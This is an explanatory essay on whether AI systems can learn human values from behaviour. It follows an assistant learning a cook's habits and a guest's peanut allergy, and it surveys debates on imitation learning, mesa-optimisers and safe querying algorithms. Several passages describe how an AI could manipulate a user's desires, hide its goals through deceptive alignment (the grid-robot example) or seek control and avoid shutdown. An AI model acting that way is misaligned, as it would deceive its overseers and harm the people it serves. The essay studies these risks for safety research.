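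An assistant can also go wrong if it can influence Ana. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. The same purchases fit a rational person with new tastes or a manipulated person with old ones. Even if the assistant assigns a very low probability to new tastes, it may expect to do better by its own measure if it gives Ana a desire that is easy to satisfy. It could, for example, make her crave instant noodles and then serve them every night.

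### Even a perfect prediction doesn't mark the mistakes

Christiano poses the problem without limits on data or computing power. He imagines a lookup table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem", since real learners have much less data and computing power, and considers it wide open.

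Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but the table already predicts everything, so accuracy gives the learner no further guidance. The table includes the 20 evenings with peanut oil in the salad dressing but doesn't label them as mistakes. Christiano says that more accuracy leads only to "human mimicry". A machine would also need a model of human errors, which he doubts is any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

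The machine also can't identify Ana's values by working out what her brain is built to achieve. Christiano thinks that if there is a principled answer to what it is built to achieve, it is probably something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by her values. He also allows that cognitive science might eventually show that the original question had no well-defined answer.

He makes an exception for narrow tasks. People drive from one place to another more or less rationally, so a simple model of their errors is good enough. He doesn't expect the same approach to work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy. He cares about the problem because ordinary progress in AI will probably produce good predictions of human behaviour without solving it.

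### But people do this every day

People are good at inferring what others value, which is odd if behaviour alone can't reveal it. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that we routinely infer other people's goals even from actions that fail, which is how we know when to offer help. Their program can do something similar, but only because it assumes that the agent it observes plans in a particular way, searching a limited distance ahead, acting and then planning again.

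Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the no-free-lunch result applies to human observers as much as to machines. If people agree about each other's values, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning type 1 vs type 2*, Armstrong attributes these assumptions to an evolved capacity for empathy that is similar across people. When Ana uses it to judge her own values, she gets much the same answer as her friends do when they judge hers.

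He cites this capacity's errors as evidence that it comes from human evolution and not from pure logic. For example, people attribute motives to the weather and the stock market. He expects that humans and aliens would also misread each other, however much information each side had.

This reply explains how people infer each other's values, and it makes the result less alarming. If humans share most of the necessary assumptions, a machine might only need to acquire them. Armstrong accepts in *Dehumanisation errors* that there is a rough universal way of getting from human behaviour to human preferences, and that we can call departures from it errors. But he adds that people's versions of it don't agree perfectly, so some uncertainty will always remain. A machine also has no reason to share these assumptions by default. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he argues that a superintelligent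 AI could predict and manipulate people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, without being wrong about any fact.

### Were people ever a planner plus a reward?

The researcher Steven Byrnes objects to the model itself. In the discussion of *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning type 1 vs type 2*, he writes that people aren't made of a planner and a reward function, so it is no surprise that there is no best way to split them into those parts.

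He thinks a learner could acquire the everyday concept of wanting in the same way as any other concept. Suppose a new factory worker hears a colleague say several times a day that a machine is "flooping". The worker gradually notices that this usually goes with a certain noise, a loose belt or a gear out of place, and forms a usable concept with vague boundaries. Similarly, someone could show aliens labelled examples of people who want to take a walk or braid their hair, and plenty of unlabelled video. The aliens would form a concept of wanting that mostly matched ours, even if their own motives were nothing like ours.

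Armstrong replies that a doorknob exists in the world, even if the category is vague, whereas a goal is an observer's interpretation of an agent. Two very different interpretations can be equally valid even for someone who knows every physical fact. He also says that the paper covers any agent pursuing a reward, including one that is inconsistent or sometimes acts against its own interests.

Byrnes says that he isn't contradicting the paper, and the labels in his proposal are the kind of information the paper says behaviour can't supply. Someone who labels Ana's peanut-oil evenings as mistakes has made the normative assumption. Armstrong himself writes in *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* that learning preferences takes at least some supervision, and that the key question is how much. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes a similar approach to the one Byrnes suggests,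 training a system on behaviour from tasks whose rewards are already known.

The objection shows that the theorem doesn't rule out machines learning what people want, but not that they can learn it from only behaviour and a preference for short explanations. Byrnes also agrees that his concept would have edge cases where even people couldn't say what someone's motivation was.

### Does the difference matter if the predictions agree?

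Physicists don't worry about theories that make identical predictions. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong invents a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts it will move. No experiment could favour general relativity over the angel theory, but this doesn't matter, because anyone who wants to predict an orbit can use either one.

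Preferences are different, he argues, because someone may build an AI to maximise them. A commenter on the post gives the example of a man who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. One theory is that he would prefer to drink less coffee but can't wake up without it, so the AI should help him cut down. Another is that he really wants heroin, as his behaviour after trying it would confirm, and is making a mistake by not trying it. Both theories can predict the same behaviour until someone acts on one of them.

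*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that a record of behaviour may not be enough to choose the right action reliably. Suppose that two possible worlds would produce the same record, but that the right action is different in each. In one, Ana would want the assistant to leave the peanut oil out of the dressing, and in the other she would want it in. The assistant sees the same record in both worlds, so its chance of leaving the oil out is the same in both. If that chance is q, it is right with probability q in one world and at most 1 − q in the other. These can't both be above one half, so however long the record is, the assistant is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds.

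The proof fails if the assistant can get a direct and reliable statement of what Ana prefers. If it asked her about the dressing, she would presumably say that she hadn't read the label. But her answer, like her horror at finding the bottle, is more behaviour to interpret. It settles what she prefers only if the assistant assumes that she knows why she acted as she did and is telling the truth.

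## Can a learner grasp how people plan before it grasps what they want?

Armstrong and Mindermann assume a learner that knows Ana's complete policy. A real assistant has to learn about her one evening at a time, and it can recognise that she plans long before it recognises that she cares about her friend's allergy. So there may be a period when the assistant can plan a dinner as well as Ana can but would still serve her friend peanuts.

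### When a hypothesis earns its length

A simplicity prior lets us work out when such a period would begin and end. Each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight, and giving one of Ana's decisions twice the probability that a rival gives it makes up for one extra bit. We can therefore measure both effects in bits, and a hypothesis that is 10 bits longer than its rival catches up once it has saved 10 bits in predicting her decisions.

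Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 200 bits to describe a general planner and some everyday goals, such as cheap and tasty dinners. Suppose also that the assistant gives Ana's actual choice each evening a probability of 80% with the planner and 20% without it. This fourfold increase saves 2 bits per decision, so after 100 decisions the planner has saved the 200 bits needed to describe it and its goals.

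Ana's care for her friend takes another 30 bits to describe. Suppose three quarters of the dinners she would otherwise cook contain peanuts. When he visits and she serves no peanuts, a hypothesis that includes her care gives this a probability of 1 instead of 1/4, which again saves 2 bits. But he comes to only one dinner in 100, so saving 30 bits takes 15 visits, or 1,500 dinners. If Ana makes one decision per evening, the assistant takes a little over three months to learn how she plans and about four years to learn that she cares about the allergy.

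| Decisions observed | Net bits from including the planner | Net bits from including the care | Best hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −100 | −29 | Ana has no plan |
| 500 | +800 | −20 | Ana plans, and ignores the allergy |
| 1,500 | +2,800 | 0 | Ana plans, with even odds on the allergy |
| 2,500 | +4,800 | +20 | Ana plans, and cares about the allergy |

After 500 evenings the friend has come five times, and Ana has never served him peanuts. If she didn't care, the chance of that would be about one in a thousand. But the assistant started with odds of about a billion to one against her caring, so they are still a million to one against.

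In general, a part of a hypothesis pays for itself after

(bits needed to describe it) / (bits it saves when it matters × how often it matters)

decisions. A value that never affects the recorded decisions never pays for itself.

The formula doesn't imply that planning always comes first. If Ana's dislike of coriander takes 10 bits to describe and saves 1 bit every second evening, the assistant will learn it in 20 evenings. The length of a description also depends on what the learner already knows. An assistant that had watched thousands of other households deal with allergies might need only 3 bits to describe one more, and would then learn the friend's allergy by the second visit. The values most likely to be learned late are the ones that rarely affect the data and don't resemble anything the learner has seen elsewhere.

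### Why training might produce a planner

Neural networks don't do this accounting explicitly, but their training may have a similar tendency. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers when training would produce a *mesa-optimiser*, a model that itself searches through possible plans for one that scores well on an internal objective. One reason to expect this is that search is a compact way to store behaviour. For example, a training process that favours short descriptions might have a single long maze as its task. Listing every turn takes a long description, but a general method for solving mazes is fairly short, so training could produce a model that can solve any maze even though it has seen only one.

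Variety in the data has a similar effect, and Hubinger and colleagues describe it with a toy model. The training process has P bits of effort to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of options that remain. It can tune the model's response to each of N different situations, or it can give the model the ability to do x bits of searching for itself, which costs f(x). The tuning has to be divided among the situations, while the ability to search is available in all of them. Each situation therefore gets

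(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If P = 1,000 and each bit of search uses up 20 bits, then f(x) = 20x. With 10 situations, each bit of search adds 1 bit per situation but removes 2 bits of tuning, so the best model doesn't search at all and gets 100 bits per situation. With 100 situations, each bit of search removes only 0.2 bits of tuning, so the best model puts everything into search and gets 50 bits per situation, compared with 10 from tuning alone. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this mathematical model makes many questionable simplifications. But in a kitchen with a million combinations of ingredients, tuning every response separately would clearly take many bits.

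They add that a model of people may need a planner because people plan. To predict human choices, a network might have to run something like human judgement, "complete with internal motives", and could then reuse the same machinery for itself.

This explains how training might find a planner, but not which goals the planner would have. Hubinger and colleagues expect that some wrong objectives will usually be simpler than the right one, because so many more wrong objectives agree with the training data. There are about a million binary strings shorter than 20 bits, and about a trillion shorter than 40. If the right objective takes 40 bits to write down, the training data would have to rule out every shorter string that describes a workable goal. They conclude that ruling out the simpler objectives gets exponentially harder as the right objective gets more complex.

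Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason why competence might come first. Training usually improves each part of a network while taking the other parts as they are, so a part that is useful on its own tends to develop before one that depends on others. Suppose a network first learns how its actions affect whether a dinner is cheap and tasty, which already improves its score. Learning that such dinners are good only if they don't hurt anyone requires that first part and something more. They therefore suggest that the network would first become good at pursuing a *proxy*, a goal that usually goes along with the real one, and only then perhaps move towards the real goal. Their argument is informal, and they offer no experiment to support it.

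Penalising slow models might not help. The penalty makes a planner less likely to appear, because searching takes time, but it also makes any planner that does appear more likely to have a proxy goal. Working out at every step how a dinner affects everyone's wellbeing takes time, and a planner can save that time if its goal is simply a tasty dinner.

### Krueger's argument

Krueger applied this kind of worry to imitation. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* he argues in three steps:

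1. If we train a flexible model with a reasonable simplicity prior to imitate human decisions, it should end up with a good approximation of the process that produces them. That process includes planning.
2. We shouldn't expect the model to learn exactly the right process.
3. So imitation might produce an AI with a planner whose aims differ from ours. Such a planner would probably have instrumental goals and be dangerous.

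*Instrumental goals* are things that help with almost any other aim, such as having more money or avoiding being switched off.

In Krueger's example, a person's planning has a limit. She may look only a certain distance ahead, or there may be a ceiling on how good any outcome can seem to her. The AI might infer a version of her planning that lacks this limit.

Suppose Ana looks only one week ahead. A chest freezer costs €200 and would save her €5 a week, so within her week it loses her €195 and she doesn't buy it. A planner with no such limit calculates that the freezer will repay its price in 40 weeks, and buys it. On an ordinary evening both planners would soak the same beans and cook the same curry, so a learner couldn't distinguish them by watching. A simplicity prior initially favours the planner with no limit, because "looks ahead" takes a few bits less to describe than "looks a week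 ahead". Buying a freezer is harmless, but a planner with a long enough horizon would also benefit from acquiring much more money, and much more control over other people, than Ana would ever think of seeking.

Krueger mentions several ways the argument could fail. Mistakes in the imitation may be fairly harmless, and engineers could restrict the model to prevent planning-like solutions. He also says he is quite uncertain how much the issue matters.

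### Would the evidence rule out a superhuman planner?

Michael Cohen and Krueger argued about this online in 2019. Cohen had proposed putting willing people in a house with a computer, recording what they typed in response to images, videos and sounds, and training a program to imitate them. Many fast copies of the program might then help prevent anyone from building a dangerous superhuman AI.

Cohen first took Krueger to mean that an imitator might learn how people plan before it learned what they want, and would then plan like a human towards some inhuman goal. He didn't think this would cause a catastrophe, because human-like planning for roughly human-like goals seemed to him nothing like an attempt to take over the world. Krueger replied that he was worried about superhuman planning, because most reasonable priors would presumably treat it as simpler than human planning.

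Cohen's answer was that the data would rule this out. Consider a planner so capable that, for most goals, it would try to take over the world. For each goal, there is a hypothesis that the person being imitated plans this way to achieve it. All these hypotheses predict that the person will do something drastic, but in the data she does ordinary things. Cohen concluded that the learner would immediately eliminate all of them.

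The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a superhuman-planner hypothesis gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to Ana cooking dinner and going to bed, while a hypothesis with human-like planning gives it 1 in 2. Each such evening shifts the odds towards human-like planning by a factor of 500, or about 9 bits. Even if the superhuman-planner hypothesis is 200 bits shorter, 23 evenings are enough to outweigh that advantage.

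Krueger's own example is harder to rule out, because a planner with an unlimited horizon mostly behaves like Ana. Still, people often pass up long-term gains. If the limit on Ana's horizon takes 10 bits to describe, and including it saves 2 bits each time she ignores a long-term gain, which happens one evening in 20, the savings equal the 10 bits after 100 evenings. The planner in the earlier illustration also needed 100 evenings, so the assistant might learn that Ana's planning is limited at about the same time as it learns that she plans.

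A missing value can go uncorrected for much longer. The assistant that ignores the allergy predicts correctly on 99 evenings in 100 and loses only 2 bits on the other. Cohen acknowledged that a hypothesis with human-like planning and a slightly wrong goal could keep some of its weight after a number of observations. He had already judged that case harmless, so the disagreement about superhuman planners doesn't settle how bad a slightly wrong goal would be.

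### A dangerous moment during training?

Krueger called Cohen's reply "a very good argument" but was still deciding whether it settled the matter. He still had doubts because he was imagining a neural network, while Cohen's reasoning was about an ideal learner that weighs all hypotheses at once. A network might learn in a series of sudden insights. It could first find that planning explains much of the data, and only later that the planning is bounded, uses certain rules of thumb and has certain restrictions. Between those insights, it would go through a dangerous period of planning without the human limits.

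The reply identifies a real gap, because a learner can't eliminate a hypothesis without a better one to replace it. An ideal learner has the human-like hypothesis from the start. A network that hasn't found it yet may keep an unrestricted planner for a while, even though that planner predicts many decisions badly, because its other hypotheses are worse.

But an imitator in training usually only makes predictions. The training process compares them with what the person did, and nobody carries them out. If Ana's assistant predicts in week three that she will empty her savings account to buy a wholesale food business, the prediction gets a bad score and her savings are untouched. The dangerous period matters if someone puts the network to work too early, or if the planner can affect the rest of its own training. Cohen planned to freeze the program only once its operators were satisfied with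 it. An imitator that keeps learning while in use would need another safeguard. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2022) analyses one, a rule for asking the human when the imitator is unsure.

Another participant thought the problem might persist after training. The first agent to form inside the network would be only roughly accurate. Further training could improve its predictions equally well by making its values more human or by making it better at working out what humans do. The participant thought the second more likely, and expected the resulting agent to be somewhat like a person but more rational and with stranger values.

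Cohen answered with a theorem about a predictor that always uses its most probable hypothesis. If the true hypothesis starts with some probability, then with enough data the predictor's probabilities for all future events come arbitrarily close to the true ones. He agreed that the worry deserved attention when engineers search for a good hypothesis by rules of thumb instead of comparing every hypothesis, as they do in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover the period before the predictor has enough data, when an assistant might plan well but be missing one of its values.

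### Slightly wrong values, seven billion times

Cohen had said that seven billion human-level imitators, one to monitor each person, would be enough to secure the world against dangerous AI. Wei Dai, who also took part in the discussion, asked why it wouldn't be a potential catastrophe for that many copies to have inhuman values, if together they could take over the world.

Cohen answered that people could stay in charge of the imitators. Whoever controls what an imitator observes can offer it rewards and threaten it, as they could with the person it imitates. Staying in charge would then be like keeping power over a very large number of humans, a problem that Cohen said had historically been solvable. Dai doubted that anyone had ever solved it very robustly, and worried that so much power would corrupt the values of the humans who held it.

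Dai also pointed out that an imitator has to model human values accurately to be safe, whereas an AI pursuing its own goals can be dangerous knowing only that people want something different and will probably resist.

Cohen gave four reasons why moderate errors about values needn't be dangerous:

- An imitator that knew how its values differed from a real person's would have to contain an accurate model of the person as well. The accurate model alone would be simpler and would predict better.
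- Complete indifference to human life would be an extreme error about a human, and moderate errors seemed to him unlikely to end the world.
- The operators could give the imitators tasks that people can do and keep them content, so that only something very unlike a human would organise a rebellion.
- People pursue their goals lazily and with common sense, so accurate imitators would too.

His second reason works well for values that show up everywhere in the data, because someone who didn't care about human life at all would behave differently on most days. It works less well for a rare value. Ignoring the allergy is a small error when the assistant is judged on 500 dinners, but it could be fatal on the friend's next visit. The first reason rules out an imitator that secretly knows better, but the assistant doesn't know better. The last two reasons depend on the imitators having learned to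 respond to incentives and use common sense as people do, which seems likely because both affect so many decisions.

The number of copies of a model matters because they may all make the same mistake on the same day. Seven billion people make different mistakes, so a cook who doesn't know about an allergy doesn't endanger everyone else's guests.

### Is optimal behaviour a simpler explanation?

When Cohen and Hutter returned to the subject in the journal *AI Magazine* in November 2025, they argued that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would then accept its extinction. An AI that did both would therefore be a very bad imitation, although the data contain no examples of people with that much power. They then answer six arguments for danger, one of which is their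 own reconstruction of Krueger's. They call it the "simplicity of optimality" argument:

1. "Achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would".
2. The imitator will probably find that the optimal version is the simplest description of some of the human actions it observes.
3. In similar situations, it will then act optimally and not as a human would.
4. The optimal way to achieve X typically involves taking complete control over humanity, so that all available resources can go towards X.

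Cohen and Hutter do not dispute the first step. It is plausible as a claim about description length, because every human limitation takes extra words to describe. But finding the best possible plan can take far more computation than finding a decent one, so a network with a fixed amount of computation for each prediction may be unable to run the shortest description.

They reject the second step because no human has ever behaved optimally in the sense that the fourth step requires. People agonise for hours over the wording of a paper, and companies work for years to make smaller computer chips, but this is very different from seizing the world's resources to make sure of success. They say the argument works only if "competence" means ordinary careful work when the imitator is observing and world domination when it acts. This is a convincing objection to the extreme version of optimal planning,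 but it doesn't rule out a planner that is only somewhat more thorough than Ana. It might take some time to distinguish such a planner from her using the record of her dinners.

Their objection to the third step appeals to simplicity. Suppose that in a few situations all the recorded actions happened to be optimal. To act on this, the imitator would have to believe that people behave like perfect optimisers in situations A, B and C and like humans in most others. That description is longer than saying that people behave like humans in every situation.

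This is a good reply to a hypothesis that consists of a rule and some exceptions, but the assistant that ignores Ana's friend assumes one planner and one set of goals for every evening. The true hypothesis is longer, because it includes an extra goal that matters only when the friend comes. An argument from simplicity therefore counts against the value that the assistant needs to learn.

Cohen and Hutter doubt that anyone could put together a record consisting entirely of optimal actions, because people generally can't tell which actions are optimal. There are exceptions, such as noughts and crosses, where a short set of rules gives perfect play, but an imitator trained on a perfect record of that game would learn only how to play it.

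They also consider a looser version of the argument, which they don't attribute to Krueger. If the human explanation and the optimal one differ by only a small edit, a messy learning system might confuse them. They answer that training scores an explanation by how well it fits the data itself, and that if a better explanation is a small edit away, an advanced algorithm will probably make the edit. This is probably right for the limit on Ana's horizon, but whether it holds for her care for her friend depends on how many evenings the learner has observed. After 500 evenings, the edit that adds her care takes 30 bits to specify and has saved only 10 bits in describing the data, so a learner that favours short explanations has good reason not to make it. A learner with a much weaker preference for simplicity, or with prior knowledge of allergies, would make it sooner.

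As Cohen and Hutter note elsewhere in the paper, the fourth step's claim that most goals are best served by taking control is most plausible for long-term goals. If the assistant's goal is a good dinner tonight, gaining power over other people would take too long to be useful.

Together, their objections make it unlikely that an imitator would settle on superhuman planning because it is simpler, but they don't show that the imitator would learn every human value by the time it could plan. A system may also stop being a pure imitator. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes leading language models as reinforcement learners that training keeps close to a purely predictive model. Such systems pursue a reward, and Cohen and Hutter say their reassurance doesn't cover long-term planning agents of that kind.

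### Does a planner inside an imitator do anything?

The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that if a system can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means, then some part of the system can reason that way. The worry is that this part would conclude that gaining control over people is the best way to achieve its ends, and then take control.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what each action does before it can produce a plan. Suppose the plan describes how someone could get computers manufactured by sending emails and using a bank account. No computers get made unless something sends the emails, and the imitator runs the routine only to predict what a person would do.

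An assistant may contain an excellent planner and use it only to predict what Ana will do. If the assistant misses one of her values, such as avoiding food she is allergic to, it makes a bad prediction about one dinner in 100. If someone then asks it to choose the dinners and carries out whatever it proposes, the same mistake can harm her, even if the planner has no goals of its own.

### Agents that match the data and depart later

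Cohen's elimination argument works on hypotheses that mispredict something, so it can't rule out one that gives every past decision the same probability as the true hypothesis does and differs only about the future. Two well-known arguments describe how an agent with its own goals could produce such a hypothesis.

Christiano's 2016 argument concerns Solomonoff's full weighting of all programs, which researchers call the universal prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* later developed it with further examples. Some programs that exactly reproduce Ana's dinners do so by simulating a different universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings realise that someone may be running programs like theirs to make predictions. With little effort, they can broadcast data at random in the hope of matching the record on which the predictions are based. If they succeed, their program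 gains significant weight in the predictions, and they can then make a well-timed "mistake" that leads people in our world to build an AI that serves the beings' interests. The argument requires the description of such beings to be short, and Christiano thinks it is because "intelligent beings promoting their interests" is a simple idea.

Cohen and Hutter answer that if the beings choose at random among worlds that are important and open to manipulation, the predictor could instead suppose that the data come from a random world of that kind, with nobody broadcasting. Both hypotheses need the same number of bits to pick out our world and then find Ana's kitchen in it. They differ in whether the remaining bits describe an important world directly or describe beings who would select one. Cohen and Hutter claim that the direct description is much shorter, because the other must also include why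 the beings would pursue a scheme that takes many resources and whose success they could never verify. That seems more likely than not, but neither side has counted the bits. Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano himself considers the original argument only possibly correct for the AI systems people will actually build, and *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* says it never made sense to its author.

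In Hubinger and colleagues' argument, the agent is inside the trained network. Their example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its internal objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will play five rounds, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first round, training will alter its objective and it will go to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it can reach B in the remaining three. A robot that understands this will behave as training intends until round three. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. It requires the network to have an objective that extends beyond its next change, to understand something of what training selects for, and to expect the threat of modification to end.

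In Ana's assistant, this would be a network that predicts every recorded dinner correctly because accurate predictions protect its real goal. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original paper's examples concern reinforcement learners, so anyone who uses it against imitation needs a new argument. They reconstruct one and raise two objections to it.

The first is that an agent inside an imitator would have no reason to believe it lives in a world that continues after the current prediction. Its existence depends on helping the network predict well, which only requires understanding the computation it is part of. The belief that it is a program on a computer on Earth and will one day be free to act makes the hypothesis longer. This weakens the claim that such an agent would arise naturally. It is less clear that the belief would add much length in a network that had already learned a lot about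 computers and how people train them.

The second objection is that training would gradually remove the agent. The network must contain a predictor that works out what Ana would do. During training, the agent's only useful job is to approve the predictor's answer, which Cohen and Hutter point out takes no intelligence. A simpler network would leave out the agent and always approve the answer. The agent can't prevent this by clever behaviour, because it has only one acceptable choice at each step, while training can adjust a huge number of parameters. If the agent and the predictor share parameters, Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to decay, just as a network trained on pictures and sound would lose its ability to recognise sound if training continued with pictures alone.

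Cohen and Hutter say that this argument isn't conclusive and that it depends on how the network is built. It is strongest when the agent and the predictor share parameters, or when training penalises parameters that don't contribute to the output. If part of the agent has no influence on the training outputs, errors in those outputs won't cause training to change it, and it could persist until a situation arises in which it does have an influence.

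## How much data, and of what kind, narrows the values down?

If Ana's friend keeps coming to dinner, the assistant will eventually learn that she protects him. Theorists can put an upper limit on how badly it predicts her behaviour before then, but the limit covers only predictions. On some questions about her values, the assistant learns more from a few evenings in a changed kitchen than from a million in the same one.

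### A bound on the total error

The usual measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one evening, it is the average of ln(true probability / predicted probability) over the things Ana might do. If she is certain to serve a dinner without peanuts and the assistant gave that a probability of 1/4, the error is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. (A nat is a unit like the bit, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.)

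Suppose the assistant predicts with the weighted average of all its hypotheses, and the true one starts with weight w. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, reviews the central result, which is that the expected errors over all time add up to no more than

ln(1/w).

The average includes the true hypothesis with weight w, so the probability it assigns to Ana's whole record is at least w times the true probability. The ratio of the true probability to the predicted one is therefore at most 1/w, and its logarithm is at most ln(1/w). That logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of each evening's ratio, and its expected value is the total error, so the total error is also at most ln(1/w).

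*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) bounds the total prediction loss on error-free sequences by the length of the description in bits times ln 2. For a 1,000-bit model of Ana, the total is therefore at most about 693 nats. The bound holds even if the evenings aren't independent or similar to each other.

*Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* shows that a finite total error also limits how many times large errors can happen. With 693 nats in total, the expected number of evenings with an error above 0.1 nats is at most 6,930, or about 19 years of dinners. Bad luck doesn't raise these figures much. For a closely related measure of error, Hutter shows that the total has less than a 1% chance of exceeding ln(1/w) by 10 or more.

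The bound doesn't specify when the errors will happen. If Ana's care for her friend takes 30 bits to describe, it adds at most about 21 nats, which is 15 visits at 1.39 nats each. Those visits could all happen in one month or be spread over 40 years.

It also doesn't measure how much harm an error does. Hutter derives a bound on losses too, but only by assuming that no single loss exceeds 1. If someone who knew the true model would lose nothing, the learner loses at most 2 ln(1/w), which is 1,386 for the 1,000-bit model. That total might be acceptable if a loss of 1 means that a guest has a dull dinner, but not if it means that a guest ends up in hospital.

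The true hypothesis must also be on the list. If nothing on the list matches how Ana behaves, w is zero and there is no bound. A milder problem arises when the true hypothesis includes exact numbers, such as how often she makes fried rice, because any exact value has a weight of zero. Hutter shows that the total error then keeps growing, but slowly. With ten such numbers, each doubling of the record adds about 3.5 nats to the total.

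Finally, Hutter says explicitly that the aim is to predict the next observation, not to identify the process behind it. If the friend never comes, the assistant could stop making errors without learning anything about the weight on his safety.

### When the assistant starts cooking

So far Ana has done all the cooking. Once the assistant takes over, its mistakes affect the situations it faces next. If it starts the rice late, the rice will be half-cooked at serving time, which rarely happens in Ana's record.

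*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, reviews earlier work on imitation learning. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that if an imitator errs in a fraction ε of the situations the demonstrator meets, the bound on its error in the situations its own actions create is T²ε, where T is the number of steps in the task. If making dinner takes 100 steps and the error rate is one in 1,000, the bound is 10. A better training method reduces the bound to Tε, or 0.1, provided the imitator can usually recover from a mistake.

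All the earlier theory Cohen and Hutter found also assumed that the task restarts. A self-driving car can learn by crashing only if it gets a new body after each crash. They wanted guarantees for an imitator that has only one chance.

### Asking when the models disagree

A learner can avoid some mistakes if it is allowed not to answer. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, applied the theory of total error to a setting called "Knows What It Knows", in which a learner must either predict accurately or say that it doesn't know. In Cohen and Hutter's algorithm, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead. At each step:

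1. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight, using only the actions the demonstrator chose.
2. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The number α is small, and the programmer chooses it.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These usually add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over it asks the demonstrator to choose.

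Suppose the friend with the allergy is coming to dinner, and data from Ana's ordinary evenings has ruled out all but two models of her, which differ only in whether she cares about the allergy.

| | Curry | Omelette | Peanut noodles | Ask Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the allergy | 15% | 10% | 75% | |
| Model with the allergy | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| What the assistant does | 15% | 10% | 0% | 75% |

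Suppose also that the assistant still puts the odds at a billion to one against Ana caring. If α is 10⁻¹², it keeps the allergy model. So when the friend is there, it never serves the noodles on its own initiative, even though it is almost certain that Ana would probably serve them. When the friend isn't there, the two models agree and it doesn't need to ask.

This removes much of the danger of learning a value late. The assistant can start to cook before it believes that Ana cares about the allergy, as long as it keeps that possibility on its list. While the true model is on the list, the assistant is never more likely to choose an action by itself than Ana would be to choose it. Cohen and Hutter prove that the true model stays on the list permanently with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, or 99.9% in this example.

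The assistant's behaviour depends heavily on α. If α were one in a million, the allergy model would be excluded, and the assistant would serve the noodles three times in four without asking. Cohen and Hutter recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's weight. But that weight is unknown, and they say they can't offer general guidance on estimating it.

An earlier design used a different signal. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an agent that pursues a reward but sometimes lets a human mentor act for a whole episode. The probability that it does so is proportional to the expected information gain, which is how far the agent expects the episode to shift its weights on hypotheses about the world and the mentor. This saves the mentor's time when there is little to learn, but the agent calculates the expected gain from its own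 beliefs. If it puts the odds against the allergy at a billion to one, the expected gain from watching Ana cook for her friend is about a billionth of a nat. The agent would then hardly ever let her act unless the constant of proportionality were enormous.

### How many questions would it ask?

If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, Cohen and Hutter prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

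|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. Because the probabilities are cubed, the imitator may go on asking for ever, but less and less often. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy a bound of this kind. It would mean about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

The bound is extremely loose. With three dishes and the values of α and w from the kitchen example, it comes to about 7 × 10⁴⁶ answers, while the assistant would actually need 35. Each time Ana cooks for her friend, the odds that she cares rise by a factor of four, and after 35 such dinners the model without the allergy falls below the cutoff.

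Cohen and Hutter's test shows a similar gap. They simulated a travel agent recommending restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations start to look wrong. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the agent for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. About 12,300 of the steps in each run call for a recommendation, so it asked for help with about 4% of recommendations. The theorem's bound for this task is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight.

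When the work was posted online as *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a commenter argued that some of the looseness is unavoidable. The commenter's example has N models of a person, only one of them right, and N decisions. On one decision, all the wrong models predict the same disastrous action. On each of the others, a single wrong model differs from the rest. The imitator has no way to identify the dangerous decision, so it has to query the person every time, and most answers rule out only one model. The number of queries then grows as 1/w rather than ln(1/w). For a 1,000-bit model, 1/w is about 10³⁰¹ and ln(1/w) is about 693.

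The post's author agreed with the count but called the situation "pretty preposterous". Most wrong models of a person are wrong about many things, so the first few observations would eliminate at least half of the wrong models that start with more weight than the true one, and the next few would eliminate half of the rest. Narrowing the models down takes many questions only when the surviving ones all predict well and each goes wrong at a different point.

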